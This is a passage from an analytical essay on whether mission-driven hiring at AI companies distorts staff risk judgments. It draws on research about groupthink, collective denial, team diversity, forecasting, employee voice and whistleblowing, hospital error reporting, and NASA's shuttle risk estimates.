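| Antecedents | A cohesive group; insulation from outsiders; a leader who promotes a preferred option; no methodical way of deciding; members with a similar ideology; high stress from an outside threat; low self-esteem |
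| Symptoms | An illusion of invulnerability; shared rationalizations; belief in the group's own morality; stereotypes of outsiders; pressure on dissenters; self-censorship; an illusion of unanimity; "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the group |
| Defects of decision | Too few alternatives considered; too few objectives considered; failure to examine the risks of the preferred choice; failure to reconsider rejected options; a poor search for information; bias in using it; no contingency plans |

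Mission-driven hiring bears most directly on two of the antecedents of groupthink, cohesion and similar ideology. It also makes groupthink harder to diagnose. One symptom is belief in the group's morality, and a company that hires people for their faith in its purpose will have staff who hold that belief whether they deliberate well or badly.

### How the theory fared in tests

Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed the research that followed. The theory's last step, from defective deliberation to worse outcomes, has some support. Janis co-wrote a study of 19 international crises, which found that American presidents and their advisers got worse outcomes when their deliberations had more of the seven defects. There is much less support for the step from cohesion to the drive for agreement.

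In 1992, Philip Tetlock and four colleagues used books and articles to code ten historical decisions. They used a Q-sort, in which a rater arranges a fixed set of statements by how well each describes the group, and compared the results with ideal profiles of groupthink and of vigilant decision making. They agreed with Janis about all seven of his cases. They also found groupthink in the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany, but not in two American rescue missions where Janis had suspected it. When they modeled the causes, faults in a group's structure and procedures were strongly linked to the drive for agreement, while cohesion and stressful circumstances were only weakly linked to it.

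The people who wrote the coded accounts knew how each decision had turned out and may have described the failed groups less kindly. That makes the agreement with Janis's verdicts less convincing, but it doesn't obviously explain why cohesion mattered so little.

Clark McCauley's earlier reanalysis of eight decisions had a similar result. All eight groups were cohesive, including the two that decided well, so cohesion did not predict which groups would decide badly. A simple count of antecedents did not either, since Pearl Harbor had three of the eight on McCauley's list and the Marshall Plan, one of the good decisions, had four. The best predictors were insulation, a leader who pushed an option, and similarity among the members. Hiring by belief produces similarity, but none of the laboratory studies in Esser's review tested it, so the case against similarity rests on a few famous decisions.

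McCauley also distinguished between members who are persuaded and members who only go along. He thought the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions involved some public agreement without private belief, while in the other four bad decisions the members were persuaded. An anonymous poll could have brought out the doubts in the first two cases but not in the others. He suggested going along may be more common in groups whose members differ. If so, a poll of a like-minded staff would find fewer hidden doubts, and the company could easily take that as reassurance.

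Esser covers eleven laboratory studies. To make groups cohesive, researchers put friends together, promised the best group a reward, or told strangers that their attitudes were compatible. The effects were weak and sometimes the opposite of what Janis predicted. In one study, members of noncohesive groups censored themselves more. Leadership had a more consistent effect. Four of the five studies that examined it supported Janis, with groups under domineering leaders typically sharing fewer facts or considering fewer options. In one of the four, members accepted the leader's solution but privately agreed with it less.

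Two of the experiments come closer to measuring calibration. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues tried to build cohesion in some groups by giving members a group label to wear and having them discuss what they had in common. These groups judged their solutions less risky than other groups judged theirs, though their solutions were not better overall. They made poor decisions when the researchers also threatened to show training classes a video of any group that performed badly. Groups with neither cohesion nor threat also made poor decisions. In a later experiment, threatened groups did better if they had an excuse for possible failure.

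The other experiment, by Michael Callaway and Esser, at first found no significant effects. When the researchers regrouped the data by how cohesive members said their groups were, moderately cohesive groups made the best decisions and highly cohesive groups were the most confident. This result is only suggestive, because it appeared only in a second analysis. Still, both experiments point to the same danger for a company that judges its own risks. Feeling united may make people surer of a decision without improving it.

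Procedures seem to offer some protection. The jury that tried the carmaker John DeLorean for drug trafficking had five of Janis's antecedents of groupthink, including cohesion, but showed none of the symptoms. The researchers who studied the jury attributed this mostly to its methodical way of deciding. In an experiment, groups whose members had to account for their decision found it harder to agree and took fewer risks. But the experimenters expected accountability to help only groups that fear failure, not groups excited by the chance of a great success. An AI company may be in either state, and may move between them quickly.

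### Liking colleagues and caring about the task

Psychologists in 1950 traced group cohesion to members' liking for one another, their commitment to the group's task, and their pride in the group. These sources of cohesion may have different effects. *Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision-Making* (Mullen et al., 1994) used this distinction in a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of nine laboratory studies and found no significant overall effect of cohesion on the quality of decisions.

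Cohesion harmed decisions more when it consisted largely of personal liking than when it consisted largely of commitment to the task or pride in the group. It also did more harm in larger groups and under directive leaders.

The evidence that commitment helps groups comes from *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance* (Mullen and Copper, 1995), a meta-analysis of 66 tests with 8,702 participants. More cohesive groups performed better in 61 of the tests. The average correlation was about 0.25, so cohesion accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in performance. This was mainly due to commitment to the task, rather than members' liking for each other or pride in the group. But the studies that measured groups repeatedly suggested that success increases cohesion more than the reverse. The meta-analysis also covered only how well groups performed, which for sports teams and military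 units has little to do with estimating a risk.

On this evidence, hiring people who care about the work does not in itself make them deliberate badly, and friendship is the greater hazard. Neale's murder-mystery experiment also supports this, since friends in it seemed to play down what only they knew. But people who share a cause often become friends, so mission-driven hiring can still create this hazard. The influence of friends and colleagues may therefore be a more serious problem than that of equity, which the Anthropic employee told Carlsmith was far weaker.

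"Task" also has a narrower meaning in the groupthink experiments than at a company. The participants' task was to make a good decision. An AI company's staff may be committed to building a powerful model safely. Estimating the model's dangers is then one step toward that goal, and the estimate can turn out to be an obstacle.

### When one person's denial spreads to others

Colleagues could also deceive themselves together without liking one another or wanting to conform. *Groupthink*, by the economist Roland Bénabou (2013), shows how in a model of collective denial. Everyone receives the same news about a joint project and can either accept it or push it out of mind. People enjoy looking forward to a good outcome and suffer from dreading a bad one. Nobody has private information, so nobody can learn from the others' beliefs.

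Denial spreads when other people's denial makes the truth more painful. If colleagues ignore bad news and continue a project that will hurt everyone, an employee has more to dread and so more reason to ignore the news too. But if the colleagues' optimism is useful, as when teammates keep trying in a match they are losing, the truth is less painful and easier to face.

In a small example of the first case, news about a project is good 80% of the time. If everyone works on the project, each employee receives a payoff of 1 after good news and −1 after bad news. A fifth of this payoff comes from the employee's own work and the rest from colleagues' work. The effort of working subtracts 0.1, and looking forward to a result, or dreading it, counts a quarter as much as the result itself. When bad news arrives, employees who accept it stop working, while those in denial carry on.

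| | Employee accepts the news | Employee denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues accept it | 0 | −0.05 |
| Colleagues deny it | −1.00 | −0.95 |

When colleagues accept the news, an employee who denies it loses 0.1 through effort and 0.2 through misguided work. Expecting a result of 1 is worth 0.25, slightly less than the 0.3 lost, so the employee does better by accepting the news too.

When colleagues are in denial, the employee loses 0.8 from their work whatever the employee believes. Knowing this adds 0.2 of dread, for a total of −1.00. An employee who joins in the denial loses the full 1, plus 0.1 for effort, but can feel partly hopeful. The hope is only partial because the news really is good just 80% of the time in a company where everyone always remembers it as good. The expected result is therefore 0.6, and looking forward to it is worth 0.15. This brings the total to −0.95, so denial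 is now the better choice, even though the employee and the news are the same.

Let q be the chance of good news, H and L the results after good and bad news, and k the share of each person's result that depends on colleagues. Bénabou proves that the same company could settle into either shared realism or shared denial, for some strength of hope and dread, if

(1 − q)(H − L) < k(−L).

The left side reflects how tempted people would be to deny bad news regardless of what their colleagues did, and the right side is the loss that colleagues' delusions cause. In the example, 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 is less than 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If less than 40% of each person's result depended on colleagues, the two cultures could not both be possible. With the other numbers unchanged, both are possible only if people weigh anticipation between about 0.21 and 0.30 times as much as the result itself. Below that range everyone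 faces the facts, and above it only denial lasts. People who joined for the mission may well spend more time imagining its success than people who joined for the salary, which would move a company toward denial.

Bénabou concludes that the groups most at risk share a fate, have few ways to escape it, and work on new technologies that are usually profitable but occasionally disastrous. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never moved it. An AI company whose staff hold large amounts of its stock fits this description, and its employees can't escape a global catastrophe by resigning.

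In the model, very bad news can shock a group back to realism, but it can also push a realistic group into denial when its members' outcomes depend heavily on one another.

Leaders have more influence than their staff in the model, because a manager's mistakes usually hurt employees more than employees' mistakes hurt the manager. Subordinates therefore tend to adopt the leader's realism or denial. This fits the laboratory results on leadership, and it suggests that a company's risk judgments may depend more on how its executives react to bad news than on what its recruits believe. Bénabou also explains why a company should protect dissenters before bad news arrives. Afterward, everyone may sincerely prefer not to hear about it, and nobody will want to create the protection.

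The evidence for the model is indirect. Bénabou knew of no formal study of such wishful thinking across a whole firm, and relied on case studies and research about individuals. In the American housing bubble, for example, mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than real estate lawyers to buy a house at the peak. They apparently believed their industry's optimism, but their purchases can't show whether they influenced one another's beliefs.

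### Teams with mixed politics

If groups deliberate worse because their members share beliefs, teams with mixed beliefs should do better. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) tested this on Wikipedia in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, using about 12,600 articles on politics, 161,000 on social issues and 50,000 on science. They scored each editor from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by how much the editor had written for liberal and conservative pages, and measured a team's polarization as the variance of its editors' scores. They used a machine-learning model to grade the articles' quality on a six-level scale.

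More polarized teams had better articles, after the researchers allowed for article length and the number of edits and editors. A one-unit increase in polarization multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 for politics and about 2 for social issues and science. But one unit is the difference between a team whose members all have the same score and a team split evenly between the two extremes, and the variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. An increase of 0.04 would raise the odds by about 12% for politics and 2 or 3% for the other subjects.

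The discussion pages suggest why mixed teams did better. These polarized teams argued at greater length about a narrower set of issues, had fewer hostile outbursts, and appealed more often to Wikipedia's policies, such as the one requiring a neutral point of view. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), a comparison of the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, also treats political division among Serbian Wikipedia's editors as a strength.

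The editors chose which articles to work on, so better articles may have attracted a wider range of people. The measure of politics was also rough, correlating at only 0.35 with the party that 28 surveyed editors named. But the pattern fits the distinction the relocation-company study suggested between thinking alike and wanting the same thing. Wikipedia's editors disagreed about politics while working toward the same product under the same rules.

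In *Partisan Professionals*, Kempf and Tsoutsoura (2019) studied credit ratings, which are actual judgments of how likely a company is to fail to repay its debts. They matched 557 analysts at the three main American rating agencies to voter registration records and examined their ratings of 1,984 firms between 2000 and 2018. Analysts who did not belong to the president's party lowered their ratings by 0.013 notches more each quarter than other analysts rating the same firm at the same time. (One notch is the step from BB to BB−.) The difference is 11.4% of the average quarterly adjustment and adds up to about a fifth of a notch over a four-year presidency.

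The effect did not appear for firms that are largely insulated from the business cycle. The analysts seem to have disagreed about the economy under a particular president, and this shaped their view of firms that depend on it. Political belief affected their estimates even though they were professionals with careers at stake.

Kempf and Tsoutsoura compared individuals, not teams, and a gap between two groups of analysts doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. But the gap does suggest that a mixed team could be more accurate, because some of its members' errors would cancel out even if no member persuaded another.

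### What the shared goal has to be

Forecasting teams provide the best evidence that a shared goal can improve calibration. In a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analyzed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years.

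The winning group put some of its forecasters in teams, where they shared information and discussed their reasons. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers and colleagues, 2014) found that teamwork and training in probability each improved calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. According to Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*, teams did about 10% better than people working alone.

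The researchers also put the most accurate 2% of forecasters from the first year in elite teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate for two consecutive years, across hundreds of questions, even though some had presumably been lucky in the first year and should have slipped toward the average. The organizers had built close-knit groups with a common purpose, much as a mission-driven company does, but they chose members for their record, not their beliefs.

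Bénabou's model suggests why these teams did not drift into shared denial. A forecaster who correctly predicts a coup scores as well as one who correctly predicts that there won't be one, so neither outcome is bad news for the team. A colleague's wishful thinking lowers the team's score, and members can correct it without giving up anything they hoped for. The questions were also settled during the tournament, so members could see who had been right. *Forecasting Tournaments* adds that the winners gave teams incentives to think rigorously.

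Research on ordinary groups supports part of this explanation. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch pooled 72 studies of 4,795 groups and found that teams that shared more information performed better. Jarrett (2009), summarizing their results in *How to improve group decision making*, reports that groups did better when trying to solve a problem with a correct answer than when seeking a consensus.

A shared goal therefore seems most likely to help when accurate risk estimates advance it, whether they are high or low. "Build powerful AI safely before a less careful rival does" doesn't meet this condition, because evidence of danger sets it back. "Prevent a catastrophe" is better, since it gives people a reason to look for danger. But under that goal, missing a danger is a far worse failure than raising a false alarm, so estimates can end up too high. A team whose goal is to be right has no reason to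 overestimate or underestimate risk.

Such a team could still be made up of people who believe in the company's mission, as long as its managers judge it by its accuracy. A manager who praises it for clearing a release on schedule gives it a different goal.

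## Whether committed employees speak up about danger

An employee who notices a danger can improve the company's risk estimate only by telling someone. Psychologists use "voice" to mean voluntarily raising a concern or suggestion at work, and "silence" to mean holding it back. Critics of mission-driven hiring expect employees who believe in the mission to stay silent out of loyalty, while defenders expect them to speak up because they care how things turn out. Much of the research measures organizational identification, which is how much people see membership of an organization as part of who they are. This is only a rough substitute for hiring by belief, since people can come to identify with an employer they joined for the salary.

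### When loyal members dissent

In 2008 the psychologist Dominic Packer proposed the normative conflict model to explain why loyal members sometimes challenge their own group. In this model, a norm is whatever most members do or think. Members who identify strongly with the group follow a norm more faithfully than weak identifiers do, as long as they see nothing wrong with it. If they come to believe that it harms the group, they try to change it. Weak identifiers who see the same harm tend to keep quiet or drift away, because the group's future matters less to them.

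Suppose a team at an AI company has stopped rerunning its safety tests after late changes to an AI system. An engineer who identifies strongly with the company will go along with this while it seems harmless. Once she thinks it could end in disaster for the company, the model of dissent predicts that she will object, while a less attached colleague will do nothing or look for another job. But she may instead decide that objecting would harm the team more than skipping the tests does, and go along uneasily.

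In *Loyal Deviance*, Packer and Chasteen (2010) tested the model on students at the University of Toronto. They told the students that 84% of their peers had fairly positive attitudes toward plagiarism. Some students then wrote arguments about how this attitude could harm the group, and others about how it could harm individuals. All of them then rated how willing they were to dissent publicly, for instance by giving a speech or writing to a student newspaper.

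*The interactive influence of conscientiousness and openness to experience on dissent* (Packer, 2010) gives results for a larger sample of 145, which includes students who heard that the majority favored limits on free speech. Among students who had written about harm to the group, willingness to dissent was 0.31 points higher for each extra point of identification, with both measured on six-point scales. Among those who had written about harm to individuals, it was 0.15 points lower for each extra point, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

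The researchers randomly assigned each student a kind of harm to think about, so the experiment is good evidence that the kind of harm matters. They didn't assign identification, and strong identifiers may differ from the other students in more than their identification. The students also had little to lose, since they only said what they would be willing to do.

A bigger problem for defenders of mission-driven hiring is that the researchers told the students to think about harm, so the experiment tests willingness to speak only after someone has pointed out the harm. Group Processes Lab's *Research Program*, a summary of Packer's work, accepts that strong identifiers are generally motivated to see their group in the best possible light, so they may be slower to notice a problem in the first place. Suppose believers notice 30% of the problems in front of them and report 80% of those, while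 less attached staff notice 50% but report only 30% of those. Believers then report about 24% of all the problems in front of them, and less attached staff report about 15%. But if wishful thinking cuts the share that believers notice to 15%, they report only about 12%. A company could imitate the experiment by asking staff, before each release, to write down how the release might damage the company.

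Research on employees also suggests that commitment alone isn't enough to make people speak up. *Loyal rebels?* (2017) studied constructive deviance, which includes breaking a rule for the organization's benefit. It found that working adults who identified more with their employer did more of this only when they felt a high level of psychological discomfort. An employee who believes in the mission and is comfortable with the company's decisions would lack that motivation.

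What the dissenter says may matter too. In *Social Identity and Dissent*, a set of experiments with left- and right-leaning Israelis, people who identified strongly with their side were more willing to break with its norms when doing so also opposed the other side's norms. Participants punished a deviation more severely when it matched the other side's position, and strong identifiers were especially severe. By analogy, staff at an AI company might welcome a colleague's complaint that the company is becoming too much like its rivals, but resent one that echoes outside critics, even if the second is better supported.

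Packer also found that, in the same sample of 145 students, more conscientious people were more willing to dissent, but only if they were also high in openness to experience, a trait that includes curiosity and independent thinking. This held for both kinds of harm and didn't depend on how strongly people identified with the university. Packer had collected the data mainly for other purposes, so the result needs a dedicated test. If the result holds up, employers could find people willing to dissent by looking for both traits in recruits, without requiring them to believe in the mission.

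### Nurses and federal whistleblowers

Some of the field evidence that commitment reduces silence comes from hospital nurses. In 2008, Subrahmaniam Tangirala and Rangaraj Ramanujam published a study of nurses who withheld information about critical work problems. Tangirala's *Individual, group, and leader influences on employee communication in high-reliability contexts* reports that identification with the workgroup and commitment to the profession both reduced silence. Both effects were stronger in groups with a better procedural fairness climate, meaning a shared view among members that decisions were made fairly. Nurses were also more likely to stay silent when their supervisor had high status, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2008). Tangirala warned hospitals that giving nurse-supervisors more authority, a common recommendation for improving patient safety, could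 therefore make nurses less likely to speak up.

As Morrison and Wheeler-Smith (2010) point out, the nurses reported their own silence. Someone who hides problems from colleagues may also hide their silence from a researcher, or may forget times they said nothing. Dedicated employees also don't always speak up. *Employee silence in healthcare* starts from the puzzle that highly dedicated professionals stay silent about problems they know are important, and reports that programs to encourage speaking up have had disappointing results where the culture doesn't support it.

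Whistleblowing is a more drastic way of speaking up, in which someone reports wrongdoing to an authority that can act on it. Brewer and Selden (1998) used data on federal employees from the US Merit Systems Protection Board and found that whistleblowers were motivated by concern for the public interest, performed well, and reported high job commitment and satisfaction. These findings contradict the familiar picture of whistleblowers as disgruntled employees and are close to what defenders of mission-driven hiring would predict.

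But a survey of current employees misses people who reported wrongdoing and then quit or lost their jobs. The whistleblowers who remain may be unusually satisfied because their employers treated them well. The omission could matter, because the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) found in a follow-up to its 1983 study that the percentage of employees claiming reprisals for their disclosures had risen. The data also can't show whether concern for the public led people to report wrongdoing or whether they came to describe themselves as concerned for the public after reporting it.

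### Wrongdoing for the company's sake

Commitment can also lead people to protect the company at others' expense. In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) studied unethical acts that employees commit to benefit their employer. An AI researcher would be doing this if they softened a worrying passage in a system card to protect a release.

The researchers expected employees who identified more strongly with their organization to commit more of these acts. Their two field studies found only that strongly identified employees were more likely to commit them if they also believed strongly in repaying good treatment. The studies measured attitudes that employees already had, so they can't show that identification or gratitude caused the misconduct. If gratitude does contribute, generous pay could encourage misconduct even among staff who care little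 about money. An Anthropic employee with a stake worth millions might feel indebted to the company as well as financially invested in it.

Umphress and Bingham (2011) propose that such employees lose sight of the moral side of what they are doing, a process they call neutralization. This might come easily to employees who believe in the mission, because helping a company that exists to make AI safe already feels like a moral act. Bingham told BYU News that Enron was a "high-mission, strong-values organization." Its case shows that fraud can happen at a company with a strong mission, though one case can't show that a strong mission makes fraud more likely.

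The danger may be greatest when employees identify with the organization to an extreme degree. *Where there is light, there is dark*, a review of the harms of organizational identification, describes earlier work on "over-identification", in which people's needs come to depend almost entirely on belonging to the organization. Such people may suppress their disagreement and support unethical behavior. Packer's engineer can object because she can compare what the company does with what she thinks it should do, but someone whose only standard is the company's can't make that comparison.

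### Fairness against loyalty

Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) argue in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* that most cases of whistleblowing involve a conflict between fairness, which requires treating everyone alike, and loyalty, which favors one's own group. In one experiment, 142 people wrote short essays on why it is more important to be just than loyal, or the reverse. They then rated how likely they would be to report seven offenses, ranging from taking a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. On a seven-point scale, those who had argued for fairness averaged 4.98, compared with 4.47 for those who had argued for loyalty. The difference was largest when the offender was a relative or close friend, and almost disappeared when the offender was a stranger.

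Another experiment came closer to real behavior. Online workers wrote about the importance of either fairness or loyalty among their fellow workers, then saw sloppy work supposedly done by one of them. Those who had written about fairness were more willing to recommend blocking that worker and to report a breach of the rules than those who had written about loyalty (4.36 against 3.72).

These experiments can show causation, but they had no neutral group, so we can't tell whether praising fairness made people report more or praising loyalty made them report less. They also concern an individual who has done something wrong. At an AI company, the danger may come from a decision that a whole team made in good faith, and someone could object to it without getting anyone in trouble.

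In *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019) looked for the same conflict in a 2010 survey of 42,020 federal employees. In the previous year, 1,764 of them had seen illegal or wasteful activity and reported it to someone who could act, while 1,312 had seen it and told nobody, so 57% of these witnesses blew the whistle. Each extra point of concern for others on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of reporting by 1.32, which would raise a 57% chance to 64%. Each extra point of loyalty on a four-point scale multiplied the odds by 0.88, which would lower a 57% chance to 54%.

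The effect of loyalty is small, and it became statistically uncertain when the researchers controlled for how frequent and costly the wrongdoing was. Only about 4% of the incidents involved a danger to public health or safety, while 60% involved waste, and people might weigh loyalty differently when lives are at stake. Witnesses answered after deciding whether to report, so some may have described their values in a way that justified their choice.

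To deal with that last problem, the researchers asked 150 US workers about their values before mentioning whistleblowing. Concern for others again went with greater willingness to report wrongdoing, and loyalty with less. But the follow-up measured intentions, and people often don't report things they say they would.

### Colleagues, company and purpose

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from studies using "loyalty" and "identification" for attachments to different things.

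| Study | Attachment measured | Outcome | Evidence of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packer and Chasteen | The university community | Stated willingness to dissent | For the kind of harm, but not for identification |
| Tangirala | The workgroup and the profession | Nurses' own reports of silence | None |
| Brewer and Selden | The public interest and the job | Reporting wrongdoing | None |
| Umphress and colleagues | The employer | Unethical acts to help it | None |
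| Waytz and colleagues | Friends, family and fellow workers | Willingness to report; judging a worker's sloppy task | For the essays on fairness and loyalty |
| Dungan and colleagues | Coworkers and agency combined; separately, the public | Employees' own accounts of whistleblowing | None |

The federal survey measured loyalty by how much people would worry about getting someone in trouble, hurting the agency's reputation, damaging relations with coworkers or seeming disloyal. A high score could reflect love of the agency, affection for a colleague or fear of what others would think. The survey measured concern for others partly by whether serving the public was important to people when seeking or staying in a job, which is close to what an employer looks for when it hires for a mission. Greater concern for others went with more reporting. But the same scale also included whether people would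 make "enormous sacrifices for the good of the agency", which Dungan and colleagues admit could mean loyalty to the agency or commitment to a greater good.

The evidence suggests that employees are more likely to speak up when they are attached to a purpose that includes outsiders than when they are attached to their coworkers, but loyalty to a group doesn't always suppress reporting. Dungan and colleagues mention an experiment by other researchers in which reminding people of loyalty to their group increased their intention to report unethical behavior. Waytz and colleagues suggest presenting whistleblowing as a "larger loyalty" to society. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that would-be whistleblowers choose between loyalties, and that how abstractly they think about the situation affects whether they side with a narrow group or a more inclusive one.

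When a release would help an AI company but endanger the public, an employee loyal to the purpose of preventing a catastrophe has a reason to object, while one loyal to the company has a reason only if the danger would also hurt the company. Many committed employees hold both loyalties, and they may not notice a conflict if they think the company's success will keep the public safe. An interviewer could ask candidates what they would do if the company betrayed its purpose, which is a better test than asking how much they admire the company. Some employees at AI companies have faced that situation and dissented. Their colleagues may not see the dissent as loyalty, since, as *Redefining Loyalty* (2026) observes, groups often treat members who challenge their norms as traitors.

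### Whether speaking up feels fair and safe

Whether procedures seem fair may explain why commitment sometimes leads people to speak up and sometimes to stay silent. Commitment gives people a reason to raise a problem, but they also need to believe that managers will listen and won't punish them. Consistent with this, Tangirala found that commitment did more to prevent silence in groups that saw their procedures as fair.

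The federal survey supports only part of the explanation. Employees who thought their organization fair were somewhat more likely to report wrongdoing and, if they reported it, more likely to use internal channels. The explanation also predicts that fairness would strengthen the effect of concern for others, but it didn't noticeably do so. The two studies measured fairness differently, one as a climate shared by a workgroup and the other as each employee's opinion of matters such as hiring and discrimination. Fear of reprisal predicted what people said they would do but not what they had done, although those who put more weight on anonymity and protection were less likely to have reported anything.

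Employees can have reasons to stay silent even when they're safe from punishment. Witnesses in the survey were less likely to report wrongdoing if they tended to worry that a problem might not be serious enough or that they lacked proof. Vendrov, the early Anthropic employee, kept quiet about his doubts for a similar reason. People who suspect that a model could cause a catastrophe will rarely have proof, so a company that wants to hear from them has to make clear that it welcomes concerns based on weak evidence.

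The organizational researcher Amy Edmondson found that the climate for discussing mistakes can vary greatly between wards of the same hospital. She later made "psychological safety" a widely used term for the belief that one can speak up without being humiliated or punished. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) describes wards where nurse managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. In more punitive wards, managers tended to wear business suits, and a nurse who had made an error said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old". Edmondson attributes the differences to particular doctors and nurse managers rather than to the hospital's culture as a whole. If AI companies are similar, a chief executive's openness is weak evidence that a junior tester feels able to contradict a team leader.

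### Why better teams can report more errors

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, found that the detected rate of drug errors was higher in hospital units whose members rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly, with a correlation of 0.74. She had expected well-led units to make fewer errors. The study compared eight units at two teaching hospitals, where trained investigators spent six months looking for errors by reviewing charts, visiting daily and collecting confidential reports. The detected rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient-days.

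The most likely explanation is that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, ranked the units by how openly their staff discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with one clear exception. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports and 0.31 for errors that chart review also found. Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error were not linked to the unit qualities the study tested.

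These correlations are imprecise because they come from only eight units. Edmondson also warns that her data can't separate the errors that staff made from those that investigators detected, so she can't say whether open units were safer. She didn't measure nurses' commitment to their patients.

The study still gives reason not to judge an organization's safety by how many problems it reports. Suppose one AI team has 20 near misses in a year and reports 16, while another has 30 and reports 6. Anyone who only counts reports will think the second team is safer. Managers who rely on those reports will also underestimate the risk, however carefully they reason.

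An independent audit can help estimate how much each team reports. Suppose auditors search both teams' records and find half of each team's near misses, whether or not anyone reported them. They find 10 for the first team, which had reported 8 of them, and 15 for the second, which had reported 3. This suggests that the first team reports about 80% of its near misses and the second about 20%. Dividing each team's total reports by its reporting rate gives 16/0.8 = 20 and 6/0.2 = 30, the correct totals. If auditors mainly find the obvious incidents that staff also tend to report, this method will overestimate the reporting rate and miss the hidden problems.

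Outsiders can make the reporting problem worse. If journalists, investors or regulators treat every disclosed incident as proof of carelessness, the company with the most candid staff will look the most dangerous, and its managers will have a reason to prefer employees who report less.

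## What NASA and the US nuclear navy show

In NASA's space shuttle program and the US Navy's nuclear submarine force, devoted staff judged the risks of dangerous machines for long enough that outsiders could compare their judgments with what happened. These cases are better evidence about dedication than about hiring, because investigators mostly recorded how people worked, not why they were hired.

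### A thousandfold disagreement

In January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official inquiry's report, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

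NASA flew 135 shuttle missions in all and lost two, about 1 in 67. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and 39% at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. Two losses are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, and it could plausibly have been anywhere from 1 in 550 to 1 in 20, but they are enough to reject the managers' figure.

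The engineers seem to have been too optimistic as well, at least about the early flights. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used what NASA had learned in 30 years to recalculate the risk to earlier crews, and found that it barely fell over the first 25 flights. The recalculated risk for the first crew was about 1 in 12. A news story quoted on collectSPACE gives 1 in 10 for the 16 flights up to and including Challenger's last. If the risk was 1 in 10 per flight, NASA had only about an 8% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so either it was lucky or the recalculated risk is somewhat too high.

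Some of this danger was not apparent at the time. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, estimate that the real risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis would have shown then. Such an analysis would therefore have put the risk at roughly 1 in 50. The engineers' estimate was within a factor of two of that figure, but the managers' was about 2,000 times lower.

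Managers and engineers served the same mission, so devotion to it can't by itself explain the gap between their risk estimates. Feynman suggested that managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to keep government money coming, or that they may have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so poorly with their engineers. Only the second explanation would make the gap a failure of calibration.

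The engineers didn't all agree either. For the shuttle's main engines, an independent consultant put the chance of failure at 1 or 2 in 100, and engineers at NASA's Marshall center put it at 1 in 300. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, said 1 in 10,000, and NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000. The consultant, who presumably had the least to lose from a high estimate, gave the highest one, but four estimates can't establish a pattern. The flight record doesn't show who was right, because even if the risk were 1 in 300 per flight, there would be about a 64% chance that no main engine would destroy a shuttle in 135 flights, and none did.

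Feynman gathered many of these opinions after the accident, when engineers had an obvious reason to raise their estimates. But launch records also suggested a high risk. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no people. They had written in 1985 that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

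### How the O-ring problem became normal

The failure of a rubber O-ring destroyed Challenger. O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's two booster rockets against hot gas, and in the years before the accident the gas had eroded them on several flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that before both shuttle accidents, technical experts "defined risk away" by repeatedly treating such anomalies as normal. She calls this the normalization of deviance.

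The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the process in detail. It isn't independent support for Vaughan's theory, since she largely wrote the relevant chapter, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

The designers had expected no erosion, so the first damage violated the specification. Engineers analyzed it and concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and NASA kept flying. That decision set a precedent, and when erosion recurred, engineers took it as evidence that the joint was behaving as predicted. When the erosion got worse, they widened the range of damage they considered normal.

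NASA officials even found reassurance in the damage. On one flight, the erosion went a third as deep as the cut that had made a ring fail in a test, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge in which an ordinary load cracks a beam a third of the way through, which means the design has failed even though the bridge is still standing.

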